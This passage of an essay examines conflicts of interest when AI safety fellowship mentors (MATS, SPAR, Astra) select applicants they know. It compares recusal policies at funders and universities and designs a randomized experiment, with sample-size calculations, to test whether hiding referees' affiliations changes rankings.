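Judging work without names does little when a mentor already knows the applicant, so programs also need a rule for that case. No safety program seems to have published such a rule for choosing fellows. SPAR tells its mentors that they "make all the decisions", including what to ask applicants and whom to accept.

For winter 2024–25, twelve advisers from the field rated the 87 people who applied to be MATS mentors. MATS says it required the advisers to flag conflicts of interest and took the flags into account when averaging the ratings. At least three advisers reviewed each application, with one exception. MATS describes its system as a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. The choice of fellows has fewer safeguards, because a mentor may be the only judge in her stream even when a friend is among the applicants.

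Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has a much fuller policy for its own staff. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* notes that ties to grantees can give staff useful context but also create conflicts. People who investigate grants must list family, partners, close friends, former employers and professional mentors or mentees whose interests might overlap with their grants, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team may then recommend telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. The Astra mentors who investigate grants at Coefficient Giving would have to declare a former mentee who wanted a grant, but the public summary doesn't make clear whether they would have to declare one who wanted a fellowship.

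Someone other than the person with the tie should make the decision, because very few of the Spanish professors assigned to judge their own doctoral students stepped down.

Institutions differ in how strictly they treat ties to former students. STScI's *Conflicts of Interest*, the rules for awarding observing time on the Hubble telescope, treats a recent former student or adviser as a conflict. York University's *Conflict of Interest Policy for Connected Minds Competitions* makes committee members disclose a current or former trainee among the applicants but doesn't always require them to withdraw.

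Friendships are harder to write rules for. The *Conflicts of interest policy* of Wellcome, one of the largest private funders of medical research, covers any tie that an outsider could reasonably see as a conflict. In AI safety, where people share offices and sometimes houses, that could include many mentors. The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker that is now closing, also tried to cover more than financial and professional ties in a draft policy it published for comment as *Request for Feedback*.

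Full recusal works poorly for fellowships because a mentor has to supervise whoever gets the place. Nanda would have nobody to choose from if he had to withdraw from every decision about a trainee. Recusal can also fail to remove a mentor's influence. If she is the only person who knows the applicant's work, her colleagues may ask for her opinion and follow it.

An independent reader would work better. When a mentor wants to rank a former student, coauthor, close friend or housemate, someone from another stream would read that applicant's work test alongside those of two close competitors, with the names removed. If the reader preferred a competitor, the mentor would have to explain her choice to the program's staff. For weaker ties, such as a conversation at a workshop, a note in the file would be enough. The Spanish exams support treating close and weak ties differently, since the bias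 there came mainly from close ties.

The extra work looks manageable. Streams took up 519 people in summer 2026. If a tenth of them had a close tie to the mentor, and an independent reader spent an hour on each case, this would take about 52 hours, or roughly half an hour for each of MATS's 100 mentors. Mentors would also have to disclose friendships they might prefer to keep private, so the form should record how close the tie is but not what kind it is.

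### Hiding affiliations at random

None of this would measure how much a program's mentors favour insiders now, but an experiment could help. For a random half of the applicants who have an in-network referee, the program would hide the referee's name and employer from reviewers but leave the text of the reference. Because the split is random, the two groups should be equally able on average.

MATS's records cover only referees at safety organizations, and in summer 2026 streams ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had one. Suppose hiding the affiliation cut this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, each half would need

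(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.196 × 0.804 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.196 − 0.10)² ≈ 211 people

A slightly more careful formula gives 214. MATS had 250 such applicants that summer, so it would need about 1.7 cohorts, or two in practice.

But the 250 include people who never reached the last stage, where mentors read the references. In the earlier example for the empirical track, about 115 applicants with a safety-organization referee reached that stage, and streams ranked 33% of them, compared with 16% of the rest. If hiding the affiliation removed that whole advantage, the experiment would need about 100 people in each half. It would again take a little under two cohorts, because each cohort has fewer eligible people but the difference to detect is larger.

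Two cohorts would be enough to detect only a large effect. The effect may be smaller, because many applicants with these referees also have more research experience, which reviewers would still see. If hiding the affiliation lowered the rate from 33% to 25%, MATS would need about 500 people in each half, or nearly nine cohorts, to detect the difference.

The program would have to edit the files carefully. A résumé that lists six months at a safety organization reveals the referee's employer, and so does a reference that mentions "our lab". If reviewers can guess what was hidden, the experiment will understate the effect. Competition for places could make it overstate the effect, because an applicant whose referee is hidden may lose a place to one whose referee is visible. The gap between the halves would then be wider than the drop MATS would see if it hid everyone's referees.

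Even a clear fall in rankings wouldn't prove favouritism. A mentor who can't tell who wrote a reference should give it less weight, for the same reason that an honest program discounts what Marta's supervisor says. Rankings would fall whether mentors had been using the referee's name as evidence or as a reason for favouritism, so the program also has to track how the fellows perform.

Suppose that over two cohorts each half contains 250 applicants. At the rates above, streams rank 49 people with visible referees and 25 with hidden ones, and if two thirds of them get places, that makes about 33 fellows and 17. Say their average ratings are 7.5 and 7.7. If hiding the affiliation only ever kept people out, the 16 extra fellows in the visible half had an average of

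(33 × 7.5 − 17 × 7.7)/16 ≈ 7.3

These fellows, whose ratings average 7.3, got in because of their affiliation. If other fellows who only just got in also average about 7.3, the affiliation was probably informative. If the others average 8, the program has been passing over better applicants for connected ones. But with ratings as spread out as in the ninth cohort, chance could move the 7.3 by nearly a point either way, so two cohorts could reveal favouritism only if it lowered ratings a lot.

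A program could learn more from the same applicants by randomizing within each person's file. If someone applies to four streams, MATS could show the referee's affiliation to two and hide it from the other two, then compare the decisions. Readers who don't know the fellows could grade their final reports, so that mentors aren't rating people they chose. Several programs could run the same experiment and pool the results. Astra would be a good place to start, because it asks for network referees and so probably has a larger share of applicants who can take part.
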